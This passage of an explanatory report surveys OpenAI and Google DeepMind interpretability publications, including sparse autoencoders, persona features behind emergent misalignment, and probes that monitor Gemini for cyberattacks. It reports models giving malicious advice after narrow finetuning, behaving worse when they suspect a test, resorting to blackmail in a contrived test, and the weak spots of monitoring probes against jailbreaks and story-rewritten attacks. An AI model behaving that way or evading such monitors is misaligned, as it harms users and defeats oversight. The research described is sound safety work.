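| Weights of the model | Public since 2019 | Closed |
| SAE weights | Full set | Not released |
| Code | Public | Same code, but useless for GPT-4 without its activations |
| Viewer with example texts | Yes | Yes, for the 16-million-feature SAE |
| Place studied | Three quarters of the way through 12 layers | Five sixths of the way through an unstated number |
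| Length of each activation list | 768 numbers | Not stated |

Gao and colleagues disclose more about the training of the GPT-4 SAE than about GPT-4 itself. They state that they trained the SAE on 40 billion tokens, in sequences of 64, and had to split it into 512 parts. They lacked the computing power to train it until it stopped improving. They don't give the source of the tokens or the total computing power used. They also studied smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and found that larger models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy, but they don't give the models' sizes.

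The GPT-2 release let outsiders continue the research. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) hosts versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, which visitors can search by typing in their own text. For GPT-4, visitors to OpenAI's viewer can see only the texts OpenAI chose to show. Gao and colleagues write that a large fraction of the GPT-4 features' random activations don't yet fit a single meaning, but measuring that fraction would require the SAE and the model.

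OpenAI's announcement lists what it was releasing but doesn't explain why the GPT-4 SAE was missing. In the paper's acknowledgements, Gao and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken, a lead author of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, for feedback on an earlier version of the manuscript. OpenAI was evidently willing to let a competitor's researcher read a draft about GPT-4. This is little evidence of how secret it considered the SAE weights, since the draft may already have left out everything sensitive.

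### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

A year later, OpenAI used an SAE to explain a safety problem. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

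To find the cause, the researchers compared features before and after the bad training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features that they had trained on the underlying GPT-4o model before it was trained to chat. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Then they added each feature's direction to the normal model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious, and subtracted it from the badly trained models' activations to see whether their answers improved. Of the ten features with the largest effects, the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. They called it the toxic persona.

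OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and that rewarding bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence for the whole explanation, because the ten features don't reproduce the exact mix of misbehaviour that each badly trained model shows.

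The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the well-behaved ones. It also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misalignment. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues warn that theirs was an easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a close copy of the model from before it became misaligned.

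The paper provides a lot of material for repeating the training experiments, including the synthetic data and the prompts used to generate it. A full table lists the SAE's settings, such as the learning rate, 64 active features per token and 136 billion tokens of text. The paper doesn't include a download of the SAE, and it describes the layer only as the middle one. Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on text from GPT-4o's training data but illustrated its features with passages from two public collections, WebText and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so readers can see what a feature responds to without seeing what GPT-4o was trained on. The researchers note this substitution but don't give a reason, which could be copyright, privacy or commercial secrecy.

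OpenAI's announcement, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), pointed researchers to open-weight models that another group had made misaligned. Fellows at Anthropic then looked for similar features in Llama and Qwen. They released code and sparse autoencoders with their post, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), and visitors to Neuronpedia can now turn the features up and down. Outsiders can therefore test OpenAI's general idea in other models, though not in GPT-4o.

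### Short posts on the alignment blog

OpenAI opened its Alignment Research Blog on 1 December 2025, with one introductory post and two technical ones. *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, posted on LessWrong, explains that its author had joined OpenAI's alignment team that January and found more safety research there than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. Most of the researchers didn't use LessWrong either. Some of the work may therefore have gone unpublished before December 2025 because it had no suitable venue, rather than because of hazard or competition.

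Two of the blog's early posts continue the persona research. For the first, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted a method that doesn't need a "before" version of the model. They took a bad reply and a good reply to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each. Testing millions of features one at a time would cost too much, so they used an approximation:

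δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a token, ā is its average over many texts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient, g, measures how the loss on the reply changes when the activation changes slightly, and a lower loss means a more likely reply. Suppose the gradient along a feature is −0.2, and the feature measures 5 on this prompt but 1 on average. Then δ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by roughly 0.8 and make the reply less likely. Subtracting δ for the good reply from δ for the bad one shows which features favoured the bad one.

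The researchers tried this on a model trained on bad health advice, and on another that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. They called it the provocative feature, because it was most active on heated political argument and its direction pointed towards words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Steering with it affected both kinds of misbehaviour more than steering with any other feature they tested. It is surprising that one feature affects two such different problems, and another lab would have good reason to check the result. But the post doesn't include an SAE or name the models, so readers can't tell whether the one that endorsed users' beliefs was ever a product.

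In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour studied the features that training on bad advice had weakened. The feature that weakened most is normally very active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up cut misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model he tested, and the answers stayed coherent. The post lists the ten strongest features with their labels and the words closest to each, but doesn't include the dictionary.

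### Small models trained to be readable

The most complete release since the GPT-2 SAEs came from a different line of work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models meant to be easier to understand from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and was less able to combine unrelated concepts.

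The models were small GPT-2-style models trained only on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as many parts of a model as they could while it still performed well. They replaced each removed part with its average value, so that it carried no information about the specific text. The remaining parts formed the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

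One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections, which are enough to do the task when everything else is switched off. The model fails the task if the circuit is removed.

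A circuit for lists allowed a more convincing test, because the explanation of it predicted a failure that nobody had seen, which is much better evidence than fitting known behaviour. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that a long enough list would fool the model, and it did. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

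Such explanations still take a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a LessWrong post on the paper, the team concedes that sparse models take so much compute to train and run that OpenAI will probably never build a leading model this way. As an alternative, the paper includes early experiments with bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

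OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the experiments, along with the circuits and the code for viewing them. The methods section describes the training data only as Python code. A ready-to-run copy of one model is on Hugging Face as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) has hosted features from the work since February 2026.

Other researchers soon used the weights for a study that would have been impossible with only a viewer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single weight can have a meaning by itself. In OpenAI's coding model and another sparse model, a substantial share of the nonzero weights did, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

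### How regular the output is, and who produced it

| Date | Work | Model studied | Released besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Neuron explanations | GPT-2 XL | Explanations, scores, viewer, code |
| December 2023 | First SAEs | GPT-2 small | SAE weights |
| March 2024 | Transformer Debugger | GPT-2 small | Tool, code, example texts |
| June 2024 | Large SAEs | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | Code, GPT-2 SAEs, viewer for both |
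| June 2025 | Toxic persona | GPT-4o | Synthetic data, prompts |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse models | Small Python models | Model weights, circuits, code |
| December 2025 | Two blog posts | GPT-4o, unnamed models | Feature lists and examples in the text |

OpenAI's output is irregular. It published four releases in 13 months, then no major paper for a year, then another burst in the second half of 2025. Wang and colleagues do cite a 2025 study of probes from that gap, by Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing, who had both worked on the neuron paper.

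The gap began just after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The paper on GPT-4's features appeared three weeks later, credited to the Superalignment Interpretability team. Its authors thank a colleague, David Farhi, for supporting the work after Sutskever and Leike left. Ten people wrote the 2023 neuron paper, and only two of them, Gao and Mossing, also worked on the persona or weight-sparse papers.

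By December 2024, the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) described the people behind the neuron paper as "departed but not forgotten". Their departure may have caused the gap, but a large paper can take a year even when nobody leaves, and the new blog suggests that researchers had unpublished work. Gao, Mossing and Dupré la Tour also stayed long enough to lead the 2025 projects, and in December 2025 Dupré la Tour and Mossing credit an interpretability team.

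OpenAI had also become more interested in understanding models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI called this approach immediately useful and said research on internal mechanisms had so far been less so, but added that written reasoning might become less informative over time. A list limited to studies of internal computation leaves out this part of OpenAI's work.

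In 2026 OpenAI's 2025 persona paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, in a version by Wang and colleagues with two extra authors, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted its 2025 weight-sparse paper. The GPT-4 SAE paper had already gone through a conference, so independent reviewers with the power to reject have now judged all three of OpenAI's main papers since 2024. Anthropic's thread doesn't have this check. However, the reviewers had no more access to GPT-4 or GPT-4o than other readers.

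New work on internals is harder to find. OpenAI's list of publications from spring 2026 includes a study finding that models struggle to control their written reasoning. In November the front page of the alignment blog featured a cheaper way of testing model safety and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Neither page is a complete record, and OpenAI may report findings about internals in its system cards, as Anthropic does. The dismissals of three safety researchers in October 2026 don't explain the scarcity of new work that year, because they came near its end and none of the three had been an author of these papers.

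## The published record of Google DeepMind: Gemma Scope and the team updates

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes papers, large collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and informal posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The collections are all for the open-weight Gemma models. For Gemini, the team has published measurements and descriptions but no SAEs or transcoders. OpenAI similarly released SAEs for GPT-2 but not for GPT-4, though the Gemma tools cover far more than the GPT-2 ones. The Google DeepMind team is also unusually frank in its posts about what failed.

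### Two collections for Gemma

The first collection, Gemma Scope, came out in 2024 and covered Gemma 2. Its successor covers Gemma 3 and keeps the same basic design, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Both have SAEs for three places in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds to.

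Most of the SAEs use a rule called JumpReLU. A feature counts as active only if it passes a threshold learned in training, and it then keeps its full value. In section 1's toy example, a threshold of 0.5 would give the code (3, 0, 0), which drops the faint legal tone without shrinking the French feature. For Gemma Scope 2 the team also set a target, T, for the number of active features, A, and added this penalty to the copying error:

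penalty = λ · (2/T) · (A − T)²

With a target of 100, an SAE with 110 active features pays 2λ and one with 120 pays 8λ.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, each in a base version and a chat version.

| Tool | What it does | Models | Layers | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Copy the activations at one place | All five | Every layer | About 16,000 or 256,000 |
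| Extra SAEs | The same | All five | Four layers | Up to about 1 million |
| Transcoders | Imitate one layer's MLP | All five | Every layer | About 16,000 or 256,000 |
| Crosscoders | Find features spread over several layers | All five | Four layers together | About 64,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Imitate all the MLPs together | The two smallest | All layers together | About 256,000 or 512,000 |

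An ordinary layer of a base model has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders, and so does the matching layer of the chat version. The transcoders come with and without a "skip connection", an extra linear map from input to output. The skip connection handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features only need to capture the rest.

Cross-layer transcoders were the hardest to train because they need decoder weights for every pair of layers. Twenty layers make 210 pairs, counting each layer with itself, and forty make 820, so doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples the size of the tool. That is probably why only the two smallest models have them. McDougall and colleagues saved computing power by using a variant of Leo Gao's routines (Gao is the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-4 paper), and they used trained single-layer tools as the starting point for the multi-layer ones. Google DeepMind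 says it stored about 110 petabytes of data for the release. The technical paper gives the learning rate and batch size but not the total computing power used or money spent.

The licence, CC-BY-4.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the tools, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page explains which SAE to choose and how to load it in a few lines of code. People who don't write code can use Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demonstration on Neuronpedia that concentrates on safety-related features in the largest chat model.

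The team trained the base SAEs on text from the same mix as Gemma 3's own training data, which remains private. For the chat SAEs, it used two public sets of user prompts and had Gemma write the replies, so other researchers could reproduce that training much more closely.

McDougall and colleagues say they released the tools because the first collection had led to good outside research and tools that span layers could help people study more complex and potentially harmful behaviour. The body of the paper has no risk assessment. Its list of suggested projects includes finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so the team evidently expected some users to look for weaknesses. Gemma's weights are public, so an attacker could already train such tools, though at considerable cost.

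The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, and the release came in December. This gap is weak evidence about publication review, such as the reported six-month embargo on some of the lab's papers. The team was still editing after the cover date, as shown by the reference list, which includes an October paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The early-access phase mentioned in the credits would also have taken time.

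### The progress updates

Google DeepMind published its first progress update in 2024 and credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration. The post collected first steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results that the team thought would interest other researchers but did "not yet meet our bar for a paper". The series has been irregular. The team's index, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, lists a second update in March 2025, two strategy posts in December 2025, and five research posts within a week in June 2026.

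Publishing informally let the team share ideas it wasn't sure of. The March 2025 update, for example, describes a penalty on features that are active on a large share of tokens. Such features are often hard to interpret, but the team warned that the penalty might merely split each one into several rarer features that were no easier to understand. The team later used a version of the penalty in Gemma Scope 2, where it removed every feature active on more than a tenth of tokens.

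### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues titled the main result of the March 2025 update *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, but couldn't check them against a model's true features because nobody knows what those are. The researchers therefore compared SAEs with a much simpler tool on a practical task.

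The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the nine-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2. The researchers expected SAEs to do best on kinds of prompt that the probe had never met. A simple linear probe can pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training examples, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidents. They set up the test as follows:

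1. They collected 4,046 training prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.
2. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also made some prompts that only looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained.
3. They trained one probe on all the activations and others on one or more SAE features.
4. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training.

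The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features fit them well but scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAEs made generalisation worse, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

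The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because the original Gemma Scope trained its chat SAEs on ordinary text instead of conversations. More training on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, to check whether useful information had been lost. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAEs that had more training on conversations. The reconstructions were evidently missing information that the probe needed to generalise.

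SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the test data. In an early version of the test, an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed this and other flaws before the final comparison. Without these fixes, the linear probe would probably have learned the same false clues, so its near-perfect score was partly due to the SAEs. Still, Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the flaws by other means.

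One commenter objected that the test was unfair because the linear probe was trained on labelled examples of a human concept, while an SAE is meant to find whatever concepts the model uses. If Gemma represents harmful intent slightly differently from the labels, an SAE that correctly finds Gemma's version will still do worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues had already listed a similar possibility, and were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform the probe. But a safety team wants to detect harmful intent as people define it, so for that purpose it doesn't much matter why the SAE fails.

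This result came from only one task on one model, and the team said it wouldn't have changed direction on this result alone. Other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper co-written by two members of the Google DeepMind team, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets. But an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found a slight advantage for SAEs, which Smith and colleagues attributed to harmful content being spread over more of the prompt.

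The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. It also wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and "plausibly never will be". Other labs could save a lot of money if they accepted this view, so a reviewer who cared only about competition would have had a reason to object to publishing it.

The same team released a much larger set of SAEs nine months later. This didn't contradict its earlier criticism, which was only that SAEs are a poor choice when researchers already know which concept they want to find. McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to trace circuits and explain strange behaviour. They also invite others to repeat the comparison between SAEs and simple methods.

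### From complete explanations to practical tests

In December 2025 the team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and now wanted to solve specific problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI. The team said each project should have a "North Star", the long-term goal, and a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would be good evidence of progress towards that goal. It also advised researchers to start with the simplest methods and try complicated ones only when those fail.

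The team's example was the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in section 2. The model had a perfect score on misalignment tests partly because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from Claude's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A single pair of prompts was enough to produce this effect, and SAEs did no better.

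The team also wrote in the post that it had made "significant tactical errors" by judging SAEs on how accurately they copied activations with few features. It didn't know how small the copying error had to be before an SAE became useful, so it could conclude little from a better score. The team thought it had learned almost nothing in six months about whether SAEs could make any activation understandable.

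Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about the new direction. One thanked Neel Nanda, the team's leader, and said that most people change course quietly, but added that the failure had been foreseeable. Another worried that research chosen for its payoff within ten years would miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted where theirs would lead. The team had argued only that most additional researchers would achieve more by testing their work on practical problems, not that everyone should abandon the older goal. Anthropic's team has since announced a similar change of priorities.

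### Probes for catching cyberattacks in Gemini

Probes did so well in the March 2025 test that the team suggested using them to monitor leading models. By January 2026, Google was using them to monitor Gemini. The paper on those probes, by Kramár and colleagues, is the lab's most detailed account of interpretability work on its commercial model. It reports tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, cheap version.

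The simplest probes average their scores over every token, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose an attack takes up 90 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores zero. In a 180-token prompt the average is 5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the paper's longest tests, it is 0.001. The probe the researchers selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the attack scores 10 in both prompts. However, any harmless window can then cause a false alarm. One of the other designs they tried flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

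The error rates are absolute figures:

| Test | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks, short | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
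| Missed attacks, over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Publishing figures like these lets readers check the claims. According to a figure caption in the paper, the probes perform better than language models. In the main results, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower overall error than any probe, though the uncertainty is large. The printed totals also don't match the stated weights. Kramár and colleagues write that a missed attack counts 5, a false alarm on a security-related conversation 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50. Those weights give Flash an overall error of about 3.1%, not the printed 2.04%. A weight of 2 for missed attacks reproduces the printed totals. Flash beats the selected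 probe with either weight, and by a wider margin with the stated one.

The paper gives most costs as ratios, including the ten-thousandth given in section 1. One combination, which uses Flash only when the probe is unsure, costs about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and makes fewer errors. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The paper doesn't convert these ratios into money or processor time, so a competitor can learn which method is cheaper but not what Google spends.

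Readers also can't work out how well the probes perform in public use, because the paper doesn't report how common attacks are or what threshold Google uses in practice. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the selected probe performed as it did in testing, it would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. The researchers do say that attacks are very rare, which is why they penalise false alarms so heavily.

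The paper also omits details about Gemini and the attacks. An appendix narrows the layer from "the middle" to halfway through the model, but doesn't give the number of layers. The researchers withheld the prompts they used to have Gemini turn attacks into stories. They had improved these prompts until 26% of attempts succeeded, up from 20%. Google also hasn't released the version of Gemini without safety training that they used. Releasing the prompts or this model could plainly help attackers, whereas the number of layers would mainly interest competitors. Kramár and colleagues don't explain these choices. They thank three people for "publication help" without describing it, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer asked for the omissions.

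The paper nevertheless reports weaknesses in a safeguard that Google uses. All the methods missed some known jailbreaks, and the researchers concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They repeated the comparison of probe designs on an open version of Gemma 2, using 12 datasets from earlier research, so that outsiders could build on the work.

### Gemini's flaws in the 2026 updates

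Three of the five posts from June 2026 report unflattering findings about Gemini's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it suspects a test, though many researchers assume that models behave better. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treats an artificial situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation where nothing has consequences.

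Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* examines where such habits come from. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then use reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour. The team gave the early text-predicting versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the fine-tuning. On tests of misalignment, cheating and refusals, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts, these models behaved remarkably like the finished products, which suggests that the later training changes little in these areas. One commenter concluded that Google might simply be bad at reinforcement learning for safety. Another asked whether the experiment had used exactly the same data and settings as the real product, which the post doesn't specify.

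Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates why removing bad example answers from the training data often doesn't fix the problems it is meant to fix. The team studied three of Gemini's traits: expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied the source of the answers. The resulting model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when they were Olmo's original training answers.

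They then replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, which removed the confusion about the date. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. They got the same results for blackmail with the 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently a model can still learn the trait from the remaining Gemini answers, so developers need to replace the bad examples with good ones rather than just delete them.

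These posts are hard to reconcile with a rule against publishing anything embarrassing about Gemini. But they reveal much less about its internals, because they rely on Gemini's written reasoning, its test results and experiments with its training data. In the third post, the prompts come from someone else's model. The probe paper does use Gemini's activations, but only to detect one kind of request. The team's detailed negative results about features come from Gemma, so publishing them exposed nothing about the commercial product. The final test in that experiment also included an internal chat dataset, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

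Readers therefore can't tell from the team's frankness about SAEs whether it is equally frank about what it finds inside Gemini. The team may have trained SAEs on Gemini without publishing the results, or it may never have trained any. Nanda said in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had been reading the transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning and had found "a lot of weird stuff in there", but he gave no examples. Some of what the team found may have led to the June posts, but only people inside Google can compare the posts with the transcripts.

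## What a feature dictionary reveals about a closed model

Sharing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini would disclose the model's width (the length of the list of activations for each token), which labs treat as a secret. The SAE would reveal this even though it can't produce text and is almost useless without the model's activations.

### From file size to width

An SAE with n features for a model of width d has n × d encoder weights and d × n decoder weights. That makes about 2nd weights, plus a few offsets that hardly change the total. Anyone with the file can therefore work backwards:

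d ≈ file size ÷ (2n × bytes per weight)

The formula correctly gives GPT-2 small's publicly known width of 768. An SAE for that model with 32,768 features has about 50 million weights, which take up 201 megabytes at four bytes each.

OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 has 16 million features. We can assume the exact number is 16,777,216 and, for illustration, use GPT-3's width of 12,288, since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's.

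2 × 16,777,216 × 12,288 ≈ 412 billion weights

412 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 825 gigabytes

A file half as large would mean a width of exactly 6,144. Nobody would need to calculate this, because weight files normally list the dimensions of each table.

Releasing even one feature's direction from the dictionary would reveal the model's width, d, because the direction is a list of d numbers. The same is true of a steering vector or a simple probe. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a d × d table, so releasing a lens for Claude would also reveal Claude's width.

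With a model's width known, only the number of layers is needed to estimate its total size. A conventional transformer of width d has about 12d² weights per layer, so 96 layers of width 12,288 come to about 174 billion, close to GPT-3's published 175 billion. A cross-layer transcoder would also reveal the number of layers, since it has decoder weights for every pair of layers. The estimate fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and can be much larger than this formula predicts.

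### Smaller leaks in papers and viewers

Labs also have to be careful about what they publish. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is unusually open about this. It says that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and that the paper therefore omits the model's size, leaves the units off certain plots and uses a simplified tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens).

| Published detail | What an outsider could infer | How firm the inference is | What would stop it |
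|---|---|---|---|
| Layer number together with its relative depth | Total number of layers | Nearly exact | Giving only the relative depth |
| Relative depth alone, such as five sixths | The total is a multiple of six | Weak, since the fraction may be rounded | Rounding |
| Tokens highlighted in example texts | How the model splits words | Firm for the words shown | A simplified tokenizer |
| Example texts from the training data | Those texts were in the lab's collection | Firm for each text, weak for the overall mix | Public texts instead |
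| Computing power on a plot's axis | Width | Within a factor of about six | Rescaling, for a time |
| A training setting chosen to suit the width | Approximate width | Within a factor of about two | Leaving it out |
| Features active in chats | What the lab stressed in later training | Weak | Removing those features from the viewer |

The leak through a plot's axis depends on how much computing an SAE needs. For n features and T training tokens, the number of basic operations is roughly:

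C ≈ c × n × d × T

The factor c is about 12 if the computer carries out every multiplication. Gao and colleagues estimate that skipping the work on inactive features can save up to five sixths of this, lowering c to 2. With the illustrative width and the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 SAE, the total is between 1.65 × 10²² and 9.9 × 10²² operations. A reader who knew C, n and T but not c could estimate d only to within a factor of six.

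Gao and colleagues avoided this by stating computing power as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. Their fitted curve is:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Changing the units of C changes only the coefficient, 0.056. The exponent and the floor of 0.09 stay the same, so readers can still see how quickly SAEs improve as compute increases, but not how many operations the improvement takes. Anyone who later learned GPT-4's total pretraining compute could work that out by converting the fractions back into operations.

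A minor training setting could also have revealed GPT-4's width. The training term that revives dead features uses a fixed number of them, set to a power of two near half the model's width. Gao and colleagues give this number for GPT-2 small (512) but not for GPT-4. If it were 4,096, a reader could place GPT-4's width between roughly 6,000 and 12,000.

Taking example texts from public sources keeps the training data private, but the examples can be less informative. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and The Pile, a research collection, leaving out its set of books. Neither contains the conversations on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, so the researchers warn that the examples may not illustrate chat-related features well. OpenAI hasn't named the collection behind its GPT-4 viewer in either the announcement or the paper, so outsiders can't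 tell whether the viewer shows GPT-4's training data.

Chat-related features are harder to keep out of a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text without any conversations in Claude's chat format, but several features still activated on it. One responded to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant. When the researchers set this feature to minus two times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as a person. Questions about Claude activated features for robots, ghosts and being trapped.

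A competitor would learn little about Anthropic's training methods from such features. They probably come from stories and dialogues in the original training text, and the researchers caution that they don't show that Claude has malicious goals or consciousness. A lab might still prefer to leave them out of a public viewer to avoid embarrassment.

### What happened when outsiders found the widths

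A security study offers better evidence of how labs regard width, because the researchers knew the widths and had to decide which to publish. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the widths of five OpenAI models through the company's API, the paid service that lets other programs query a model. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five results were exact.

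| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | 1,024 |
| babbage | $2 | 2,048 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | 1,536 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | Withheld |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | Withheld |

Carlini and colleagues published the first three sizes because OpenAI was phasing out those models, "so disclosing the size is not harmful". They withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. They also extracted the final layer of ada and babbage, but didn't attempt this on the other three models, to keep the weights secure. They deleted all the data from the attack.

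Nine of the paper's 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Arthur Conmy, who later co-wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Even so, the only commercial models the team could get advance permission for were OpenAI's. The attack also applied to Google's PaLM 2, but the paper doesn't give that model's width.

The researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says they notified the companies in December 2023 and waited the standard 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic didn't need to change its API because it had never offered the option the attack relied on.

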